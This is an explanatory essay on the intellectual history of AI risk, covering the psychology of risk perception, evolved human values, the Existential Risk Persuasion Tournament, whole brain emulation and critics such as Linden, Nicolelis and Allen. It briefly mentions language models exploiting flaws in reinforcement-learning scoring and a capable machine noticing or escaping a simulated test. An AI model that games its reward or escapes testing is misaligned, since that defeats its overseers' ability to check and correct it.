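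Later evidence has also complicated the bystander effect. In a classic experiment, when smoke came under the door of a waiting room, a person alone reported it 75% of the time, but a group of three only 38% of the time. Yudkowsky suggested that people ignore threats to humanity partly because everyone else looks calm. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot et al., 2020) examined security camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten, and that help was more likely when more people were present. But a street fight is easier to recognise as an emergency than a little smoke, and AI risk is arguably more like the smoke.

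These findings can at most explain why people might misjudge AI risk. Yudkowsky acknowledged that whether a machine's ability would rise slowly or suddenly was a technical question that psychology could not answer. He also applied the research on overconfidence to himself. In one study, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, and 426 of 1,000 answers fell outside them. Yudkowsky had once put a 90% chance on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, but by 2008 he called that forecast "complete gibberish".

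### Evolved minds have many drives

Yudkowsky turned to evolutionary psychology, especially the work of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, for ideas about what a machine's mind might be like. In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, they described the mind as a set of information-processing programs that natural selection built to solve problems our ancestors faced, such as choosing a mate or noticing a cheat. The view that the mind consists largely of such specialised mechanisms is called massive modularity. Cosmides and Tooby contrasted it with what they called the Standard Social Science Model, in which a baby has a general ability to learn and culture supplies nearly everything else.

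In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) placed his theory of AI within Tooby and Cosmides's framework. He described general intelligence as a large system of specialised processes that depend on one another, and divided it into five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He rejected the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence. He later wrote that Tooby and Cosmides were closer to the truth than the social scientists they criticised, but had gone slightly too far the other way.

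In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky also recalled that he had believed his paper was about AI when he was actually writing about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence. But he kept Tooby and Cosmides's account of motives, which supported two of his main claims.

One idea AI risk writers borrowed from psychology was that human values are complex. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but it produced animals with many separate desires that used to have that effect, rather than animals that think about how to have as many descendants as possible. People like sugar and fat because their ancestors needed calories, and they still like them when food is plentiful. They also enjoy sex while using contraception. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, a 2007 blog post, Yudkowsky described human values as the scattered fragments of evolution's single criterion. People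 now value love, curiosity and the enjoyment of music for their own sake.

The other claim was that a machine need not have the emotional machinery that all humans share. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, a 2008 post, explains why humans share it, using an argument Yudkowsky took from Tooby and Cosmides. Suppose an emotion needs six genes, each carried by one person in ten. If people inherit the genes independently, only one person in a million (0.1⁶) has all six. Natural selection can hardly favour an emotion that almost nobody has, so a complicated emotion has to evolve gradually, with each gene becoming almost universal before the next one becomes useful.

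Yudkowsky concluded that people can't safely predict what a machine will do by imagining themselves in its place, as they do with one another. This conclusion depends on the premise that a mind can get human motives only through evolution or deliberate design, but a mind might also learn them.

### Cannell's reply

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), the programmer Jacob Cannell argued that his fellow LessWrong readers had absorbed a picture of the brain as a collection of evolved modules from evolutionary psychology and the heuristics and biases literature. He thought that computational neuroscience and machine learning supported a different picture, in which a newborn brain has a powerful general method of learning and some simple circuitry that makes certain things rewarding, and learns almost everything else.

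When researchers rerouted signals from a newborn ferret's eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part learned to process vision. This was one piece of evidence that the regions of the brain's outer layer run broadly similar programs. Another was that this layer has a similar structure throughout.

If Cannell was right, an infant starts with a little reward circuitry that helps it learn adult human values from the people around it. A machine that learned in a similar way might pick up those values too, so the first human-level AIs could be much more like people than Yudkowsky expected. Cannell also thought that developers could test such machines in simulated worlds, though he has been criticised for making this sound too easy. A machine cleverer than its designers might notice the simulation or escape it.

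Several findings give good reason to doubt that the brain is quite so general. Regions that specialise in faces or language are in roughly the same place in nearly everyone, and damage to one can cause a lasting, specific disability, such as face blindness. Many young animals can walk within hours of birth. The ferret experiment shows that one region can take on another's function, but both regions might still have a lot of inborn structure. Some psychologists prefer a position in between. *The evolution of domain-general mechanisms in intelligence and learning* accepts that evolution produced many special-purpose learning devices, but argues that people also have general mechanisms for learning things their ancestors never met.

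Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, has since tested some of these ideas. Cannell was closer to the truth about how to build a capable machine. Developers trained one general kind of network to predict the next piece of a text, and it learned to translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems without anyone building a separate module for each skill. These language models are hard to reconcile with Tooby's (2015) argument in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, made in the same year as Cannell's, that a program which is clever about one thing is stupid about others and that no master algorithm for general intelligence exists.

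Large language models don't show that the brain works the same way. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), over 100,000 times as much. Children may learn a great deal from seeing and touching things, or evolution may have given them a head start. Massive modularity, the theory that the mind is made up of many specialized parts, may therefore be a better theory of people than it was a guide to building AI.

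The results on values are mixed. Yudkowsky imagined a machine with no human motives unless someone added them, but a model trained on human writing can imitate almost any human motive from the start, and human mistakes too. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3 the Linda problem, and it made the common human mistake of judging Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They noted that the problem may have been in its training data, which would itself be an example of learning from culture.

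A model that can describe kindness, or write as a kind person would, might not act kindly when it has a task to finish. Developers usually follow the first stage of training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, and some models have learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. Cannell's comparison with a child depends on the rewards leading the learner towards the values of the people around it, but engineers have to choose those rewards without knowing exactly how a child's rewards work.

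Yudkowsky's point about sugar and contraception has held up better than his picture of a machine without human motives. Evolution selected for reproduction, but the people it produced want other things, such as sweet food and sex without pregnancy. Training might similarly produce a system that scores well for reasons its developers did not intend. This worry applies to learned minds at least as much as to the hand-designed ones Yudkowsky first considered.

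### Tetlock and the forecasters

To estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, AI risk researchers turned to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who had spent decades measuring the accuracy of predictions. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported on about 28,000 forecasts by 284 experts, who did little better than simple rules such as assuming that things would carry on as before. From 2011 to 2015 he helped to run a team in a US government-funded forecasting tournament. Some of the team's volunteers did very well year after year, and Tetlock called the best 2% "superforecasters".

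Superforecasters' habits suited a community that already worried about overconfidence. They start from how often similar things have happened, break a question into parts, give a probability and revise it when they get new information. But they earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within a year. Tetlock warned in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the accuracy of the experts in his earlier research fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

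The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked people to forecast much further ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran it from June to October 2022. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that 89 superforecasters took part, along with 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could change their forecasts again.

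The organisers could not reward correct predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the money. They therefore paid people for accuracy on short-term questions, for persuasive explanations and, on the long-term questions, for predicting other participants' answers.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The two groups argued for months, with money offered for persuading the other side, but their forecasts hardly converged.

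By 2025 some of the short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reported how likely participants had thought AI was to do as well as it did on four measures of progress.

| Measure of AI progress | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
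| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters' median date for an Olympiad gold medal was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

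This does not show that the experts were right about extinction. Neither group was clearly more accurate across all the questions with known answers, and people's accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relationship with how much risk they saw. Many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, so a different set of experts might have given lower estimates. But anyone who thought the risk was small because powerful AI was a long way off now has reason to reconsider.

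## Could a human brain be copied into a computer?

Even if engineers never worked out the principles of intelligence, they might build a human-level machine by copying a working brain, an approach called whole brain emulation. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal dynamics, whereas a simulation only has to produce similar outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either contain the memory or report that it was missing.

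Copying a brain would involve scanning, interpretation and simulation. To scan it, technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Interpretation software then lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Interpretation must also supply values missing from the map, such as the strength of each synapse and how fast a neuron recovers after firing. In the simulation, a computer calculates the state of every neuron from one moment to the next, while a simulated body and surroundings provide input.

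The plan seemed to avoid the hardest problem in neuroscience, which is explaining how the brain as a whole produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation* that researchers would need a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, but could do without that explanation. They accepted that researchers would need some understanding of function to recognise which data matter and to test the result.

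### The 2008 Roadmap

"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" grew out of a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute hosted in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. It names 13 participants. Several worked on brains or on ways of imaging them, including Randal Koene, John Fiala, Kenneth Hayworth and Bruce McCormick. Others were the nanotechnology researchers Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosophers Toby Ord and Rebecca Roache. The participants left ethics, personal identity and the effects on society for another time.

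The workshop's central question was how much detail a copy would need. Fiala introduced a scale of levels of detail, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted for the Roadmap. The table shows how much computing power they estimated a human brain running at normal speed would need at each level, in FLOP/s (floating point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, per second). It also shows when they expected $1 million to buy that much computing power. The earlier year applies if computing gets cheaper at the pace of supercomputers, and the later year applies if it follows the slower pace of ordinary computers.

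| Level | What the model represents | FLOP/s | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing at a high level, as in classic AI | – | – |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Brain regions and the links between them | – | – |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
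| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2048 or 2093 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins combine | 10²⁷ | 2052 or 2100 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where these combinations sit inside the cell | 10³⁰ | 2063 or 2119 |
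| 10. Single molecules | The position and movement of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | – | – |

In an informal poll, participants in the emulation workshop leaned towards levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two suspected that the first emulations would need some elements from levels 8 or 9. These were guesses from a small group of people already interested in emulation.

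Any answer in the middle of the table depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour does not depend on its small-scale details. For example, a programmer can emulate an old computer by copying what it does with its bits and ignoring the electric currents in its chips. Turbulent water lacks scale separation because small eddies change the large ones, so anyone who wants to predict the flow has to model both. If the brain has scale separation, emulators can ignore the details below some level. Otherwise, a model at any convenient level will drift away from the real brain because of details it leaves out. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that this would make emulation infeasible, and that only experiments could settle the question. Luke Muehlhauser reported that when he asked Koene whether he accepted the assumption of scale separation,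 the answer was "Yes-ish".

The Roadmap listed other assumptions. Brain activity has to be computable, or any uncomputable part must make no difference to behaviour. Scientists have to understand the smallest parts of the model well enough to describe them accurately, and a practical computer has to be able to run the result. Sandberg and Bostrom also assumed that emulators would need to simulate only some parts of the body. People who think intelligence depends on the body would dispute this.

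Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power each level needs by multiplying a few numbers. For level 5, they divided the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments and allowed 1,000 operations per compartment at each of 10,000 steps a second, which makes 10²² FLOP/s. Level 6 tracks 100 chemicals in ten times as many compartments, so it needs 1,000 times as much computing power. For level 4, they assumed 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per connection and 1,000 steps a second, which makes 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but they printed 10¹⁸. Correcting the error moves the dates by four to six years, far less than choosing a different level does.

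Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if electrophysiological models are enough. On the slower of their two trends, this requires a large budget, because $1 million would not buy enough computing until 2068, while $1 billion would buy it by about 2049. The estimate covers only the computer. Koene later said that the participants largely agreed that the document was not really a roadmap. He said it dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure, and not with how to work out what an unknown piece of tissue does with the signals it receives.

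### A rival to AI, and perhaps a safer one

Emulation mattered to the AI risk debate partly because it might produce a human-level machine even if every other approach to AI failed. It also seemed easier to plan. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation had a well-defined goal that researchers might reach by extending existing technology, whereas AI researchers had no clear way to measure how far they were from success.

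The other reason was safety. An engineered machine could have almost any goal, but an emulation would start with the goals of the person it was copied from. If the first very capable machines were copies of decent, well-understood people, they might help to solve the alignment problem before anyone built less humanlike machines. Emulation also has obvious dangers, since an emulation could have human motives such as ambition and cruelty, run faster than a person, and exist in thousands of copies.

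Another difficulty was that research towards emulation might produce brain-inspired AI first. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that partial success could help AI, for instance by showing how to simulate the circuits and learning rules of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a general learning system. Such a machine might learn as well as a brain without having any particular person's memories or character. Bostrom gave this much more emphasis in *Superintelligence*, where he worried that a push for emulation would lead to brain-inspired AI that was harder to make safe than AI designed from scratch. The worry is plausible because an AI developer can use one good idea from the brain without reproducing every important part of it, as an emulation must.

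### Linden's lake of data

In 2011 David Linden, a professor of neuroscience at Johns Hopkins University, replied in *The Singularity is Far* to Ray Kurzweil's forecast that people would be able to upload their minds by the late 2030s. Linden agreed that the mind resides in the nervous system, that tools for studying the brain were improving exponentially, and that scientists would eventually solve its mysteries. But he argued that Kurzweil had confused collecting data about the brain with understanding them, and that understanding was growing only linearly while the data grew exponentially.

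His main evidence was genetics. Scientists could sequence genomes ever faster and more cheaply, but nobody could tell from the finished human genome how a fertilised egg becomes a baby. Most of the important ideas had come slowly, from small research projects. He made a similar point about the Allen Brain Atlas, a huge set of images showing where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain. Researchers found it very useful, but it had produced few "Eureka!" moments.

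Linden never said how far along neuroscience was or how fast it was moving, so his argument gives no date. It is also weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom than against Kurzweil, because emulating a brain does not require explaining consciousness or decision-making. But it does require knowing what each kind of neuron and synapse does, and collecting more images does not automatically provide that knowledge.

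Linden also attacked Kurzweil's idea of sending tiny robots through the brain to record its activity. He compared a robot seven thousandths of a millimetre wide to a Volkswagen Beetle in a car park where much larger vehicles are parked half an inch apart. The comparison is roughly to scale. Sandberg and Bostrom give the average gap between brain cells as 20 nanometres, about 1/350 of the robot's width. For a car four metres long, the equivalent gap would be just over a centimetre. Linden's picture of how tightly brain tissue is packed came from a paper co-written by Fiala, one of the Oxford participants. But the Roadmap relied mainly on slicing up dead brains, a method that doesn't require robots.

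Linden was also wrong that glia, a class of non-neuronal brain cells, outnumber neurons 10 to 1. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* gives about 86 billion neurons and 85 billion non-neuronal cells, some of which are not glia. The neuron count is uncertain, and Goriely (2024) argued in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that it could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion, but even the lowest figure would leave the ratio far below 10 to 1. Proportions also vary within the brain. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* reports 1.5 glia per neuron in one part of the human cortex and 0.4 in part of the mouse cortex.

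Correcting the mistake doesn't affect Linden's argument about understanding, but it slightly strengthens the case that a brain could be emulated. Sandberg and Bostrom had warned that if glia process information in fine detail, emulating them would increase the storage needed at least tenfold. But there are about as many glia as neurons, so including them would only double the number of cells to model.

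### Is the brain computable?

Miguel Nicolelis thought that a human brain could not be copied into a computer, even with unlimited time. Koene had dismissed his remark about unpredictable interactions among billions of cells, but Nicolelis gave a fuller argument in a 2015 interview with Miles. He said that computer scientists misuse the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple idealised computer called a Turing machine can calculate anything that a step-by-step procedure can. He argued that the thesis is about mathematics, not nature, and that some functions are not computable at all. He compared the brain to the weather and the stock market, which people also fail to predict. Because the brain came from a long series of evolutionary accidents and not from a blueprint, he thought nobody could reverse engineer it.

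Nicolelis was right that the thesis alone doesn't show that a computer could run a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom relied on a stronger version about physical systems, and listed computability as an assumption. But in his examples, Nicolelis confused unpredictability with uncomputability. Computers simulate the weather every day. Their forecasts are less accurate further ahead because small errors in the starting measurements grow, but this doesn't mean that the air does something no program could represent.

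The brain may be chaotic in the same way, since even three connected neurons can be. An emulation would then soon diverge from its original, but a distracting noise would also make the original diverge from what it would otherwise have done. Sandberg and Bostrom asked only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done. Nicolelis told Miles that no algorithm could predict what he would search for online the next day, but an emulation of him would only have to make the kind of searches he makes.

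The argument from evolution is weaker still, because people can copy something without knowing how it came to exist, as when they photocopy a letter. Nicolelis also said that a computer always gives the same answer in the same situation, but programs can use random numbers to vary their answers. He said a computer's prose would contain no metaphors or irony, but today's language models readily write metaphors.

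None of this proves that the brain is computable. Nicolelis would have a strong case if scale separation failed, or if someone found a mental ability that no Turing machine could have. Sandberg and Bostrom added that if emulations kept failing for no other apparent reason, that would be some evidence against computability. Nobody has yet built an emulation complete enough for its failure to count as evidence.

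### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, made the boldest promise about emulation. He ran the Blue Brain Project, which built detailed computer models of rodent brain tissue, and said in a 2009 TED talk that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project under his leadership and promised it €1 billion over a decade.

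Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that in 2014 Markram and two fellow executives cut much of the project's research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a protest letter, and in February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the three executives with a larger group. The project involved about 500 scientists and received €607 million, but it ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain.

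The project did produce useful science. Its researchers mapped about 200 brain structures in three dimensions and built a model of part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons. They also started a trial with 356 patients to test whether personalised brain models can make epilepsy surgery more successful. But one of the project's own scientists, writing in *Flagship Afterthoughts*, found the final results disappointing for the money spent.

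In 2020 an interviewer asked Markram whether he had failed. He answered, in Mackenzie's *The Markram Interviews Part Three*, that he had expected neuroscientists to share far more data, and that his public statements were closer to a vision than to the milestones in the grants. He partly blamed the media for the hype, although the ten-year figure was his own. By then his team was working on the mouse brain and hoped to have a first draft of all of it between 2024 and 2028. The human brain was not yet on the Blue Brain Project's plan, and he thought it would need a computer 1,000 times more powerful than the one he was using.

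The sceptics were right about Markram's timetable. His failure is weaker evidence against the Oxford plan, because his team mostly did not trace the connections in a particular brain. To model the mouse neocortex, for example, the team used sparse data to find general rules and predicted 88 billion synapses from them. Such a model may resemble a typical mouse brain, but it can't contain what any one mouse has learned.

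### Mapping is ahead of recording

Scientists have made the most progress in mapping the brain's structure. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 for the first connectome, that of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Researchers now have complete connectomes of ten worms and several complete or partial ones of adult fruit flies. A map of a male fly's whole central nervous system covers 166,700 neurons, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

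Mammal brains are much harder to map. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. Researchers have also imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, but they have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, estimated in his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that checking the tracing costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. For a whole-brain map to cost about $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

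The cost of mapping a mouse's connectome may fall quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that paying people to check the map would cost $7–21 billion and that the whole project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks that about $100 million and five years could be enough. One reason is software from Google that reduces the checking about 80-fold. Another is a technique that swells brain tissue to 20 times its normal size, which makes its connections visible under ordinary light microscopes.

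A connectome is like a circuit diagram without most of the component values, and recordings of living brains are the best way to fill them in. No one has yet recorded any organism's whole brain at the level of single neurons and single spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire). Zanichelli and colleagues define a "whole-brain" recording as one that captures more than 90% of the neurons at once. The closest attempts have covered about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's nervous system, usually too slowly to catch individual spikes.

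Current recording methods fall far short of what larger brains would require. The best optical methods can measure a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that recording a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion measurements a second, and a human brain 17 trillion. Unlike scans of dead tissue, which can take years, recordings must capture activity as it happens, without damaging the living animal.

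The worm shows that even a small brain can be hard to emulate. It has only 302 neurons, and its connectome has existed since 1986, so critics often ask why nobody has emulated it. One reason is that its body twists as it moves, which makes its neurons hard to follow. Koene argued that the neurons themselves are another obstacle, because they don't spike and each is so specialised that it is more like a region of a human brain. He thought the fruit fly was a better test, and guessed that a first draft of a fruit fly emulation was at least 15 to 17 years away, or around 2030.

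Recent models of the fly brain are impressive but far from complete. In 2024 researchers at Berkeley fed simulated sugar signals into a model of all of the fly brain's roughly 140,000 neurons. The signals spread through the mapped connections and produced activity that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But most of the model's neurons were silent, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems put a model of 139,255 neurons into a simulated body, where it walked, turned and groomed its antennae. Nexithon Technologies pointed out that it could not form memories. It is not yet an insect emulation by the Roadmap's standard, because Sandberg and Bostrom included learning in that milestone. They also proposed a good test, which is to train an animal, scan its brain and see whether the emulation remembers the training.

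Computing power is not the main obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI. The model took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. It is not a copy of a human brain, because the researchers guessed the detailed wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one has.

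Sandberg and Bostrom were therefore right that mapping was feasible, but they misjudged what would hold emulation back. In 2008 they thought the most likely limits were computing power and money for large scanning facilities, although they listed inferring function from structure among the main uncertainties. That problem remains unsolved, as Koene warned. Their faster trend for computing power was also too optimistic, as it implied that $1 billion would buy 10²² FLOP/s by 2022. Schons estimates that a human brain model with the simplest neurons would need about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 20,000 GPUs. At the same ratio, 10²² FLOP/s would take 20 million GPUs.

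Linden's central point has held up well. Wiring data has grown enormously, but researchers still can't work out a circuit's behaviour from its wiring alone. However, he separated exponential growth in data from linear growth in understanding too sharply, because the Berkeley model reproduced real feeding circuits partly thanks to a huge data set that new technology made possible. The fly results are also weak evidence against Nicolelis, since simple computable neurons reproduced some real behaviour, but a few reflex-like actions aren't enough to show whether a whole human mind is computable.

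### Would emulation still make AI safer?

Schons thinks a convincing emulation of an insect-sized brain is three to eight years away, and that a human one might come in the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars. He warns that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. At best, his estimate for a human brain is close to the Roadmap's "before mid-century", which is far too late for a strategy that depends on emulations arriving before very capable AI. Schons first became interested in emulation mainly as a way to reduce the risks from AI, but the speed of AI development has made him less sure it would help.

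The first human emulation might also not be a copy of any particular person. Schons expects researchers to build a generic human brain from measurements of many brains, because no single brain is likely to provide enough data. The argument that emulation would be safe depended on choosing a person whose character was already known. The makers of a generic brain would have to run it to find out what it was like.

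Some current projects do not aim to copy the brain's mechanisms. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Such a model could be useful in medicine. But if it only learns to match the data, it is a simulation, like the language model with the diary, and behaving well in familiar situations would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in new ones.

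Sandberg and Bostrom thought that the amount of warning people would get depended on which obstacle was overcome last. If it were computing power, emulations of increasingly complex animals would appear first and give society time to prepare. If it were interpreting the scans, computers would already be fast enough, and researchers could move from simple brains to complex ones quite suddenly. The present looks more like the second case. But Schons expects the physical work on brain tissue to keep progress slow even with AI's help, because faster computers can't eliminate the time needed for chemistry and microscopy.

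## Did building AI require understanding the brain first?

Slow progress on emulation would matter less if engineers could build an intelligent machine without copying a brain. Many critics thought that was a long way off, because nobody yet understood how a brain produces intelligence. In *Why we needn’t fear the “singularity”*, Loeb (2015), a professor of biomedical engineering at the University of Southern California, attributed fears of the singularity to "a gaggle of industrialists and philosophers who don’t actually work in neuroscience".

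Many people in AI also expected that understanding the brain would take a long time. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, asked participants when anyone would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Of the 89 who answered, 26 chose a century or more and 19 chose never, as Müller and Bostrom reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Those may be reasonable guesses about neuroscience, but they are relevant to AI only if building it requires understanding the brain first, and critics seldom argued for that assumption.

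### Three routes to the software

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a large brain research institute in Seattle, argued that building AI did require understanding the brain first. He and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review in October 2011, the week of that year's Singularity Summit, in response to Kurzweil's forecast for 2045. They argued that faster computers would not be enough, because somebody also had to write the software, and that this would take "a prior scientific understanding" of human cognition (quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011).

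According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves considered three ways to get the software needed for AI. One was for scientists to work out in detail how the brain thinks. Allen and Greaves thought this was unlikely by 2045 because discoveries about the brain, such as long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of a synapse after heavy use), come unpredictably. They also described a "complexity brake", meaning that the more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next advance.

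Another way to build AI would be to duplicate a brain. Allen and Greaves objected, much as Linden had, that even a good scan leaves out how the parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes them comparing this to simulating a bird's flight, which takes more than a complete diagram of its anatomy because the programmer also has to know how everything works together.

The last way was to build something equivalent to a brain from scratch. Allen and Greaves pointed out that AI programs worked in narrow areas and failed outside them. For example, a program might not be able to infer that a tightrope walker has good balance. They expected the complexity brake to slow AI research too. "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can’t create the software," they wrote, as quoted in *Existential risk from AI*.

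The argument failed at this step because Allen and Greaves were imagining programmers who first learn how thinking works and then write it down. The developers of a neural network instead choose a structure with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a way to measure the network's errors. A training procedure then changes each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error, and repeats this over a huge amount of data. The developers need to know that the procedure works, but not how the finished network will translate a sentence, and they usually can't explain that afterwards either.

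In 2011 there was already some reason to doubt that building AI required understanding the brain first, since natural selection had produced intelligent animals without anyone understanding how intelligence works. But most replies at the time defended a different route to AI. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. He was right that building something does not always require understanding it, but his example was brain scanning, which has progressed much more slowly than training AI models.

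AI Impacts also objected that Allen and Greaves said progress was slow and there was a long way to go, but measured neither the speed nor the distance, so nobody could derive a date from their argument. In the LessWrong discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, one reader suspected that by the time a program could make the inference about the tightrope walker, human-level AI would probably not be far off. Language models now make such inferences easily.

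Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of Allen's brain institute, had spoken on consciousness at the 2011 Summit. He made a more expert criticism of Kurzweil in February 2013, when he reviewed Kurzweil's book *How to Create a Mind* for *Science*. In passages quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*, Koch wrote that Kurzweil had mistaken one brain structure, the striatum, for cortex, and the branches of neurons that receive signals for the fibres that send them.

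Koch was more pessimistic than Linden and thought understanding of the brain grew even more slowly than linearly. His example was a celebrated 1962 paper by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who later won a Nobel Prize for their research on vision. Fifty years later, nobody had answered the basic questions it raised about the circuits of the cortex. Koch also objected to Kurzweil's picture of a brain made from one repeated part. He wrote that brains are built from hundreds of types of nerve cell, connected by elaborate rules that scientists barely know, rather than from "billions of identical LEGO blocks."

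This is a convincing review of Kurzweil's neuroscience, but as a guide to AI it has the same gap as Allen and Greaves's essay. Kurzweil may have been wrong that the cortex is made of identical blocks, but machines built from nearly identical blocks do work. Most of today's language models are transformers, which stack dozens of layers that have the same structure and differ mainly in their learned weights.

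### Is the brain a million lines of code?

In a talk at the August 2010 Summit, a year before Allen and Greaves's essay, Kurzweil tried to show that the brain's design is simpler than it looks. A press report of the talk provoked PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, who reproduced Kurzweil's calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which is two bits of information, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil thought lossless compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes. He attributed half of that to the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code at 25 bytes a line. Terry Sejnowski, who also spoke at that Summit, reportedly agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate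 the brain, and Myers was "very disappointed" in him.

Myers denied the premise that the genome contains the brain's design. He described the genome as a set of molecular tools, with some conditional logic that controls when cells use them. The brain takes shape during development, as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. "The genome is not the program; it’s the data," he wrote. He regarded development as the program.

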